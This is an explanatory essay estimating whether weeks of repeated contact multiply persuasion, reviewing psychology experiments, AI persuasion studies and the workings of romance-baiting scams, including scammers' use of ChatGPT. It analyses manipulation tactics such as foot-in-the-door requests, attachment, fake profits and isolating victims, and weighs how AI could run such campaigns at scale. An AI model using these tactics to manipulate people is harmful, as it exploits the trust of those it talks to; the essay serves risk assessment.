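# Whether a relationship built over repeated sessions multiplies persuasion

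## What a relationship multiplier is

A relationship multiplier is how many times more often people agree to a request after talking with the persuader every few days for a month than on the day they first speak. The request is the same in both cases, such as attending a meeting, lending money or signing up for a cause. Missionaries, fraudsters and people who groom children have all relied on long acquaintance, and it seems likely that people agree more often to a friend's request than to a stranger's. How much more often is hard to say, because the people still talking after a month are not a random sample of those who started.

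The answer matters for whether AI systems could recruit people at scale, because software, unlike a human recruiter, can keep up month-long conversations with very large numbers of people at once. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of a single AI conversation fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 at a later follow-up, so any estimate of what a long campaign could achieve depends on how much further sessions add.

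### Definitions and arithmetic

Conversion means that a person does, or agrees to do, the specific thing the persuader asks for. Liking the persuader or changing one's opinion does not count. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that much of the research on AI persuasion has concerned public policy and drawn on people in the United States and Britain. The distinction matters for this research because people can change their opinion of a policy considerably without doing anything about it.

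A cold request is one the persuader makes in the first conversation, with no earlier contact. A relationship phase is the repeated contact before the request. It may include small favours but no request of the same kind. Retention is the share of people contacted at the start who are still in contact when the persuader makes the request. Selection is the tendency for those who stay to have been more willing from the start.

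With these terms the multiplier is

M = p(T) / p(1)

where p(T) is the share of all people first contacted who agree after T sessions, and p(1) is the share who agree to a cold request. The request and the starting population must be the same in both. Anyone who stopped replying along the way counts as a refusal. If M equals 1, the relationship phase gained the persuader nothing, and if M is below 1 it cost some conversions.

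It is easy to overstate the multiplier M by using the conversion rate among only the people who stayed. If R is retention and q(T) is that conversion rate, then p(T) = R × q(T), so dividing q(T) by p(1) gives M / R instead of M. With 20% retention, the result is five times too high.

Measuring agreement only among the people who stay can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 strangers, 20 would agree to a cold request, a rate of 2%. The persuader talks to another 1,000 people just like them for a month, and 800 drop out. Assume that the talk changed nobody's mind and that all 20 willing people stayed. When the persuader asks, 20 of the remaining 200 agree. That is 10%, five times the cold rate, but M is exactly 1 because the same number agreed as would have agreed on the first day. Now assume that eight of the 20 willing people dropped out during the month. The rate among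 those who stayed is 6%, still three times the cold rate, but M is 0.6 because only 12 people agreed instead of 20.

The definition also limits how large M can be. Only people who are still in contact can agree, so M cannot exceed R / p(1), which is 10 in the example. If half of all people agree to a cold request, M cannot exceed 2 even if nobody drops out. M can be large only where most cold requests fail, and a large M may then add few people. If agreement rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, M is 10, but only nine more people agree for every 10,000 contacted.

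### Three explanations for a high rate

If many people say yes after a long acquaintance with a persuader, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can apply. The relationship may have made them more willing to agree, the less willing people may have left earlier, or the persuader may have made more requests.

Counting dropouts as refusals accounts for selection during the contact, but not for selection at the start. In romance-baiting scams, where weeks of friendly or romantic chat lead to a fake investment, the chat begins with people who answered an unexpected message, and they may differ from the people who ignored it. A cold rate measured on everyone who received the message would therefore be the wrong comparison. The clean solution is an experiment that randomly assigns people to the cold request or the relationship phase, then counts everybody in both groups.

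Repeated requests can produce a large ratio even without a relationship. If each request has an independent chance p of success, then k requests succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, five requests give 9.6%, nearly five times the rate for one. The real gain is probably smaller, because people who have refused once are less willing on average. But Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) found in *Once bitten, twice shy* that people seeking help underestimated how often someone who had already refused them would agree to a later request. They attribute the later agreement to the discomfort of refusing somebody twice. A fair test of a relationship's effect therefore needs the same number of requests with and without the relationship.

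### Why a relationship might raise the rate

Psychologists have described several processes through which a relationship itself could increase persuasion. The best known is gradual self-disclosure, in which two people take turns telling each other more and more personal things. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) turned this into a classroom procedure now known as "fast friends". They paired students who were strangers and gave each pair three sets of questions on slips, with fifteen minutes for each set. An early question was whom they would like as a dinner guest, and a late one was when they had last cried in front of another person. Other pairs spent the same 45 minutes on small talk about holidays, pets and haircuts. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after the small talk,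 a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

Across all three of the team's studies, students who had answered the personal questions rated their new partner as closer than 30% of similar students rated the closest relationship in their lives. Aron and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the scale differently in an experiment than for a real friend. Still, if felt closeness drove agreement, a persuader would need an hour rather than a month. The researchers thought their procedure was unlikely to have produced loyalty, dependence or commitment, which might take longer to develop. Seven weeks after one of the studies, 57% of the 58 pairs they could trace had talked again at least once and 35% had done something together, but the study had no control group to show how many classmates would have done so anyway. None of the pairs had to ask each other for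 anything that mattered, so these closeness scores cannot substitute for conversion rates.

A more recent version makes the role of disclosure less certain. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, gave 492 students a 15-minute text exchange with a partner whose answers had been written in advance by either real people or a language model. Closeness rose in all conditions, but personal questions and small talk produced similar closeness overall (4.17 against 4.06 on a nine-step scale). Among students who took the partner for a human and answered the personal questions, the model's answers produced more closeness than the human ones (4.48 against 3.85), apparently because the model disclosed more about its invented characters. Telling students that the partner was an AI reduced closeness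 but did not eliminate it. The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the students handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. The experiment therefore cannot show whether closeness changed what people were prepared to do.

Small commitments are a second route, and their effect on conversion rates has been measured. In 1966 the American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives and asked whether several men could come into their homes and list all their household products. About 22% of the women called cold agreed. Among women who had answered a few questions about soap in a call some days earlier, 53% agreed, about 2.4 times the cold rate. Another group had received an earlier call that introduced the organisation and asked for nothing. About 28% of them agreed, which is too close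 to the cold rate to show a clear difference. Having already complied with a small request therefore raised agreement much more than acquaintance alone did.

Their explanation was that people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as the sort of person who grants favours. In a further experiment, two weeks after householders had agreed to put up a small road-safety sign, an apparently unconnected person asked to install a large road-safety billboard in their front yard. Of these householders, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those who received only the billboard request. This result fits the explanation, and a bond with the persuader could not account for it because a different person made the second request.

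Researchers call the method "foot-in-the-door", and its typical effect is much smaller than these early figures suggest. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, and found that the method needed a prosocial topic, one that benefits others. The value of M implied by this correlation depends on the cold rate. If 41.5% agree cold, it corresponds to 58.5% agreeing after the earlier favour, a multiplier of 1.4. If 10% agree cold, it corresponds to about 22.5%, a multiplier of a little over 2. The meta-analysis also found that the delay between the two requests made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a long acquaintance adds to the effect of the small favours within it.

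Attachment, by contrast, means wanting continued contact with a partner and feeling distress at losing it. The theory began with infants and their carers, and Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended it to adult love in 1987. Someone attached to the persuader has a reason to agree to any request, because refusing might end the contact. Of the mechanisms, this one most plausibly needs weeks, and people seem to differ in how open they are to it. When Aron and colleagues sorted their pairs by attachment style, pairs who dismissed the need for closeness ended up less close than the rest. Pairs that included a "preoccupied" person, who tends to want more closeness than others offer, became about as close as most but wished for much more. The researchers treat these results as preliminary. If they hold, an average multiplier could hide a small group on whom a month of contact has a strong effect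 and a large group on whom it has almost none.

People are also more likely to continue an endeavour once they have put money, effort or time into it, which Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, call the sunk cost effect. They tested it by randomly assigning season-ticket buyers at a university theatre to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Everyone then held the same tickets, so the price already paid should not have affected attendance. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average and the two discount groups about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

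Arkes and Blumer give the example of someone who stays in an unhappy relationship because of all they have put into it, but they did not test it. In a chat with a stranger, people invest mostly time, and it is unclear whether investing time keeps them committed as much as investing money does. A replication team led by Nikolay Petrov tested the claim that sunk costs weigh less when they consist of time, and Chambers (2023) summed up the result in the title *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*. Research on couples finds that partners tend to be more committed when they are satisfied, lack good alternatives and have already invested more. Because this research is about who stays in a relationship, it supports high retention better than high conversion.

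### Why the gain might be small

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A new acquaintance is novel in the first few conversations but not by the twentieth. Familiarity may even reduce liking. Norton and colleagues reported in 2007 that people liked others more when they knew less about them. That finding remains in dispute, and *Does familiarity really breed contempt?* (Yamada, 2024) discusses it in connection with a new replication. If it holds for conversation partners, a month of talking could reduce the goodwill that the persuader meant to build.

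Suspicion can also grow over repeated sessions, because the other person has time to check a story, notice contradictions and ask a friend's opinion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested only one shopping session, which leaves open whether repeated contact would strengthen the persuasion or make shoppers more sceptical. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies resistance to pressure, which psychologists call reactance, as one of the processes at work in experiments where a small request is followed by a large one.

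In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found that people who had just granted a small request were less likely to agree to a large one than people who received only the large request, when the same person made both requests without a pause. If the second request came two days later or from a different person, the earlier favour made people more likely to agree. A persuader who spreads contact over weeks might avoid this resistance, but the experiment covers only two requests and two days, and a month of messages gives people many more occasions to wonder what the other person wants.

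## What one conversation with a stranger achieves

To estimate the multiplier M, we have to divide by a cold rate, p(1). Much of the recent evidence on what a persuader can achieve with a stranger in one conversation comes from experiments with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in four experiments that Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran with seven colleagues between October 2025 and May 2026.

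### Changing opinions

Three of the four experiments dealt with opinions. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text chat with a randomly assigned AI model or human persuader, and then rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A typical chat had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the effects in the table are differences from that group.

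| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
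| Debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved agreement by about 13 points. Of the participants who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it provided. The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

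In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations changed opinions no more than the fact-led ones did. The comparison was not randomised, because the persuaders chose their own approach, but it gives no sign that warmer conversations are more persuasive, at least within a quarter of an hour.

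Over a long acquaintance, the persuader would also learn a good deal about the other person, but earlier experiments suggest that this helps only a little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. In some conversations the model had the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some experiments it also had details such as age, education and party. This information added 0.43 points on average. People tell friends things they would not put in a questionnaire, so the result does not rule out a larger gain from intimate knowledge.

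In the same experiments, a written message alone produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model added 2.9 points. With the later GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions could move opinion in one conversation by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

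### Raising money

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured real donations. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had spent seven years raising money.

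Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of the AI's lead came from donors giving more, on average 12.9 pence more each. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. If conversion means making any donation, the AI and the canvassers were much closer than the difference in average donations suggests.

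An American experiment found a similar gain from conversation, and again a written message alone produced much of it. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 people divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which the researchers had chosen as highly effective. A dialogue with an AI increased donations to the foundation by 45.9% relative to a control conversation, and a written message from an AI increased them by 28.7%.

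### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg's team recontacted participants from all four experiments. In the three on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same stances again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This means 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, so dropouts are less likely to explain the difference. The team had registered its plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up.

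Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. The estimated difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage for AI remains possible. The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters a great deal to anyone who plans to ask for something months after the conversation, but not to a fundraiser who wants a single immediate donation.

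More of the effect lasts over shorter intervals. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another 42%. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, roughly a third remained after a month in a separate study of AI and election candidates.

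These figures and the later follow-up suggest that most of the loss comes early. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. The observed 14% is far above that. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different models and issues, but a small part of the change seems to last.

Two studies with follow-ups after two weeks found no decay. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above five and for strictness about acts they had rated below five. All 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days had rated some acts above five, and their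 average rating for these fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 who had also rated some acts below five, the average rating for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

The abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but neither group's later ratings differed significantly from those it gave just after the conversation. The design could also have produced some of the apparent effect, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. The control scenarios started near the middle of the scale, so they would hardly show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts was inconsistent, so even a closely related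 judgement did not reliably change along with the ratings.

The other two-week result comes from a larger sample, of 400 people. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue with an AI raised people's scores for intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The gain over the control group was 0.187 scale points both immediately and after 14 days. Moral judgements and self-descriptions may be more stable than views on policy. But a persuader who returns every few days probably finds much of the last conversation's effect still in place, whatever the next one adds.

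### Why changed opinions do not predict agreement

Apart from the donations, all of these durability figures measure what people think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the conversations that change opinions most are also the ones that get people to act. In their experiments, 14,779 adults in Britain talked for about seven minutes with an AI model whose task was to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

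The first experiment had 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. For each one, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

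These correlations compare versions of a conversation, not people, so someone who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it. The correlations are also imprecise. With only eight strategies, the second result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

A direct comparison of strategies is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. Leading people through a series of increasingly specific commitments, which resembles the foot-in-the-door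 method, raised it by 20.6 points, close to the average for the strategies other than the factual one.

In an exploratory analysis, the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effect on signing among people who had. Facts can win over sceptics who may still not care enough to sign, while people who already agree may need only a prompt. If this explanation is right, much of what a single conversation achieves is getting willing people to do something they had not got round to.

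Opinion scores are therefore a poor substitute for conversion rates when estimating M, and the error can go in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only undemanding actions, and the gap between approving of an action and taking it could well be wider when the action is more demanding.

### Choosing a product

In the shopping experiment *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search engine that listed sponsored books first, and 26.8% of the time with a chatbot that also put them first but described them neutrally. When the researchers instructed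 the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. With a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label added, it was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

These are shares of people, so they can be entered directly into the formula for M, and a cold rate of 61.2% caps M at 1.6.

The participants had come to pick a book, though, and the chatbot only had to influence which one. The researchers then offered them $1 in cash instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% of people in each condition kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, because people steered by the chatbot valued their choice as much as anyone else. It also means the chatbot did not make people more willing to give up money. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. After the researchers revealed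 which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuading chatbot.

### Strangers, small stakes and single requests

Prolific pays participants to finish a study, and fewer than about one in twenty dropped out of Hackenburg's experiments after meeting their persuader. Strangers who are messaged uninvited have no such incentive, and many will never reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people would keep up long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. The cold rates from these experiments are therefore probably too high for uninvited contact, and dividing a real campaign's result by one of them would underestimate M.

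*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also notes that its persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers, while much persuasion by text takes place between people who know each other, and messages from friends can be unusually effective. The AI's advantage over human strangers may not hold against people the audience already trusts. Another limit is that participants could give up at most £1, so the study provides little evidence about large or recurring donations.

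Many participants in the opinion experiments took part several times, but within each experiment every session was about a different issue, so none tested several conversations working towards one request. Hackenburg's team suggests future research on whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect of the first one or compound it.

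## Romance-baiting scams: weeks of chat before a request for money

Romance-baiting is a scam in which weeks of friendly or romantic chat lead to a fake investment platform. It is more commonly called pig butchering, after a Chinese expression about fattening a pig before slaughter, but many victims find that name insulting.

Criminal groups run the scam for profit and on a very large scale. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) cites a UN human rights office estimate that around 300,000 workers are caught up in Southeast Asia's scam industry as a whole. If such groups talk to people for weeks before asking for money, the weeks of chat presumably earn them more. The chat might make more people pay, or it might make each person pay more. Only the first would mean a high relationship multiplier.

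### How the groups divide the work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the scammers' work in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the field.

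They divide the scam into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers and pick out the promising ones. In the Line stage, they talk to these people daily for weeks or months, using an invented, often wealthy persona, and bring up investing only gradually. In the Sinker stage, the target puts money into the fake platform, sees fake profits and comes under pressure to invest more. Anyone who tries to withdraw a large sum meets invented fees or technical faults. Hook and Line make up the relationship phase, which ends with the first request to invest.

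In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on Hook (mass messaging) and Line (trust-building). The other 13% handled the requests for money, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues based these figures on insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and on staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. Because the 87% combines Hook and Line, it does not show how many workers were holding long conversations and how many were mostly sending greetings, though it is often used to suggest how much these groups invest in relationships.

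Few targets receive weeks of attention. Workers collect personal details in the first few conversations. The team then pursues people who have money and seem easy to manipulate, and drops those who reply rarely, keep expressing doubts or fail to develop a rapport.

In the invented example of 1,000 strangers, people left by choice. Here the group also drops people who look unlikely to pay, so it has judged nearly everyone who reaches the request able and likely to pay. A high rate of agreement among them could reflect good screening as much as good persuasion. The people the group dropped also count as refusals when M is calculated.

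Once a worker has gained a target's trust, a senior operator takes over the conversation under the same persona. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that the groups reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. A fair test of how much the relationship adds would therefore need the same specialist to ask strangers for the same investment on the first day.

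All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage, although the same researchers showed in a seven-day experiment that an AI could gain people's trust.

### What victims say persuaded them

*Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) is based on interviews with 26 victims recruited through X, Reddit and mailing lists. Each had to agree to show evidence of the scam. They were between 27 and 68 years old, 21 were men, and 14 lived in the United States. Their losses ranged from $600 to $185,000.

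The scammers spent 3 to 11 months building a bond before they brought up investments. One victim, who had talked to the scammer for nearly six months before the subject came up, recalled that "it all seemed so real and organic". The first deposits were between $20 and $125.

Other evidence points to shorter periods. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, collected victims' accounts from social media, public databases of fraud reports and news articles. In the YouTube accounts, grooming typically took weeks in cryptocurrency scams and months in scams where a romance led to an investment. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), describes a much faster operation. Traffickers had taken Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he had instructions to make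 each target fall in love within four days.

| Evidence | What the period covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Oak and Shafiq, 26 victims | Bonding before any talk of investing | 3 to 11 months |
| Acharya and Holz, romance scams with an investment | Grooming | 2 to 4 months |
| Acharya and Holz, cryptocurrency investment scams | Grooming | 3 to 8 weeks |
| ABC News, one worker's instructions | Making a target fall in love | 4 days |

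The last row gives a deadline for winning the target's affection. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There', Criminals Use ChatGPT, Gemini and Starlink*, a summary of the same investigation, describes it as a deadline for transferring money, which goes further than the Associated Press's own description of the instruction.

The longer periods are partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases. Acharya and Holz used prolonged grooming to distinguish this scam from ordinary romance and investment fraud, and Oak and Shafiq gave volunteers a description of the scam and asked whether they had experienced it. People who paid after three days of chat were therefore less likely to be included in either study, so the durations cannot show that fraudsters need months to get a payment.

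Most of the victims in Oak and Shafiq's study said the long period of bonding had led them to lower their guard. Sixteen of the 26 believed they were in a romantic relationship, and the others thought they had found a mentor or business partner. Nine said the scammer had seemed to agree with them about everything.

Long contact also gives people time to check a story, but in these cases the checks tended to reassure them. Twenty of the 26 had connected with the scammer on at least one other social network, where the profile matched what the scammer had told them. Seven had spoken to the scammer by phone and three by video. The scammers discouraged all 26 from discussing the investments with anyone else, which made friends less likely to intervene.

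Victims also had reasons to invest that did not depend on affection. Twenty-two had seen fabricated evidence of profits. Every victim's first deposit appeared to grow to between two and five times its size, and three victims withdrew some of the money. One of them was sceptical and deposited only $25. The balance soon reached $100, as the scammer had predicted, and the victim withdrew money as a gift card.

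Even an investor who trusted nobody might put in more after a result like that. Gressel and colleagues also report that scammers commonly let victims withdraw real money early on to make the platform credible. Only three of the 26 victims in the other study mentioned such a withdrawal, so seeing a number rise on a screen seems to have been enough for most people.

All 26 interviewees had paid, and they recalled the experience after discovering the fraud. To find out which parts of it led them to pay, we would also need to interview people who chatted for just as long but refused. Those people may have felt just as close to the scammer or seen the same screenshots.

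### Older romance fraud

Older forms of romance fraud provide better evidence about the relationship itself, because the victim typically expects no profit. In 2013 the psychologist Monica Whitty published a model of the fraud's stages, based on interviews with victims. In it, a person looking for a partner comes across an ideal dating profile. After a period of grooming, the scammer asks for money, often to deal with an emergency, and keeps asking for as long as the victim pays. Some victims are also sexually exploited or defrauded a second time.

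Whitty noticed that some fraudsters began with a small request and worked up to larger ones, much like the foot-in-the-door method. Others asked for a very large sum first and settled for less. The effect of the relationship is therefore hard to separate from that of other persuasive techniques here too, although there are no fake returns to account for as well. Few people would pay a stranger's hospital bill after one conversation, and it seems very likely that a romance raises the share who would.

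Romance scams do not always take months. Oak and Shafiq contrast romance-baiting with traditional romance scams, in which the fraudster asks for money quickly. In the YouTube accounts that Acharya and Holz collected, romance scams lasted between four weeks and six months, and the longest forms of manipulation, which involved repeated payments, lasted up to a year.

Victims of this kind of fraud normally pay more than once. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted roughly nine payments per romance-scam case in 2022. The systematic review *Tainted Love* (2023) cites losses of between £50 and £800,000 per victim, with medians between £1,001 and £10,000. In a measure of how many people a fraudster can persuade, a victim who pays nine times still counts once. The later payments mainly show how much a fraudster can take from someone who has already agreed once.

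### Losses, contacts and payers

Official loss figures vary with what they cover. The US Federal Trade Commission estimates that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to ABC News. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost $10 billion or more that year to scams run from Southeast Asia alone, according to The Star's *At this office park, scamming the world was the business* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. The FBI recorded $4.57 billion in investment-fraud losses for 2023, up from $3.31 billion for 2022, but many victims never report. Only seven of the 26 victims in Oak and Shafiq's study had gone to their local police, and three to the FBI.

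We can't calculate a conversion rate from these amounts, because that requires the number of people who paid and the number whom the scammers contacted. Even the number of payers is hard to estimate from a total, because losses vary so much. Among the victims in Acharya and Holz's collection who disclosed an amount, the average loss was about $24,000 on X and $247,000 on YouTube. A total of $10 billion would mean about 420,000 victims at the first average and about 40,000 at the second. These figures only illustrate how widely the estimate can vary, since neither group is representative and the collection includes victims of other frauds, such as fake job offers.

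Records from inside the compounds come closer to providing a conversion rate. Files that Koorimannil smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in a single month. The wider investigation, described in the Associated Press report *US tech powers global scam industry* (Altoona Mirror, 2026), drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. But 50,000 is the number of people at the start of the process, and calculating a conversion rate would also require the number who eventually paid.

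Most of these 50,000 people cannot have had much of a relationship with him. Workers at another compound described 12-hour shifts, and over 30 such shifts, 50,000 people would be more than two new people per minute. Koorimannil said he chatted with more than 100 people at the same time on a typical shift. If those 100 were the only ones still in contact at the end of the month, retention would be about 0.2%. The true figure could be higher, because other workers may have taken over some of the conversations, or lower, because some of the 100 were probably new. Even so, this estimate suggests that the overwhelming majority drop out early.

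A 22-year-old Malaysian named Kason spent more than a year sending greetings from Shunda Park, a compound in Myanmar with more than 3,500 workers. He told The Star that his bosses physically punished him if fewer than 5% of the greetings received a reply. That figure is only a rough indication of how many people answer, because it was a quota and the actual reply rate may have been different.

If we nevertheless apply 5% to Koorimannil's 50,000 targets, 2,500 would have replied. If 25 of them eventually paid, the conversion rate would be 0.05% of those contacted, or 1% of those who replied. Either rate could be used to calculate M, as long as the cold rate had the same denominator. Dividing the 1% by a cold rate for everyone contacted would make the relationship look 20 times more effective than it was.

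### Whether weeks of contact multiply conversion

The best argument that weeks of chat help scammers get money is that the groups keep doing it, when they could ask on the first day and use the time saved to message more strangers. They have detailed playbooks, strict quotas and managers who revise the scripts, so they have both the motive and the opportunity to learn what works. If a month of chat gained them nothing, groups that skipped it should earn more, and the others would probably copy them. The senior operators' caution also supports this, since they regard the weeks of grooming as something valuable that a clumsy request could destroy.

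This argument is reasonable, but it only supports a conclusion about income. Income per person contacted is p × L, where p is the share of people who pay and L is the average loss per payer. If one person in 1,000 would send $100 on the first day, the scammers earn 10 cents per person contacted. If one in 1,000 pays after two months of chat but loses $20,000, they earn $20 per person, 200 times as much, and M is exactly 1. Even if the delay halved the number of payers, the scammers would still earn 100 times as much. Coerced labour also keeps the cost of long conversations low, so a small gain can make them worthwhile.

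The amounts in Oak and Shafiq's interviews fit this explanation well. After months of bonding, no victim's first deposit exceeded $125. The large losses came later, over another one to seven months, as victims saw fake profits and received repeated requests. Under the definition of a relationship phase, only the first deposit is evidence about M, because every later request follows an earlier one of the same kind. Victims therefore sent most of the money that makes the scam look so persuasive during a period when the relationship was only one of several influences on them.

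Scammers can also get small first deposits without a romance. Qurium's *THE MILKING* describes an investment-fraud operation in which a "conversion" department enrols people and then passes them to a "retention" department, which continues the scam. One of its files concerns a 63-year-old Canadian who wanted to try a trading system that he associated with Elon Musk. Because he was already interested, his case is weak evidence of how strangers respond to an unexpected message. In this operation, however, the prolonged contact comes after enrolment, so its purpose can only be to take more money from the same people.

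The relationship could still matter a great deal for the large payments. Almost nobody would send $100,000 to a platform that a stranger recommended an hour ago, so the cold rate for that request must be close to zero, and even a few payers after weeks of chat would make M very high. But isolating the relationship's effect would require a comparison with people who also made a small deposit, watched it grow and withdrew some of it, without becoming attached to anyone. Some of them would presumably invest large sums too.

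The four-day deadline is harder to interpret. If months of contact were essential, a group that gave its workers only four days to win someone's affection would lose most of its income. But a worker with AI tools and 50,000 targets a month can make money at a much lower conversion rate than one who writes every message by hand. The groups may have found that shorter relationships work just as well, or that they work less well but the larger number of targets makes up for it.

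## Grooming: how long it takes and what is known of its success rate

In some prosecutions for child grooming, the police hold every message between the offender and the child. Researchers can therefore measure how long the contact lasted instead of relying on the victim's memory, as they must for romance-baiting.

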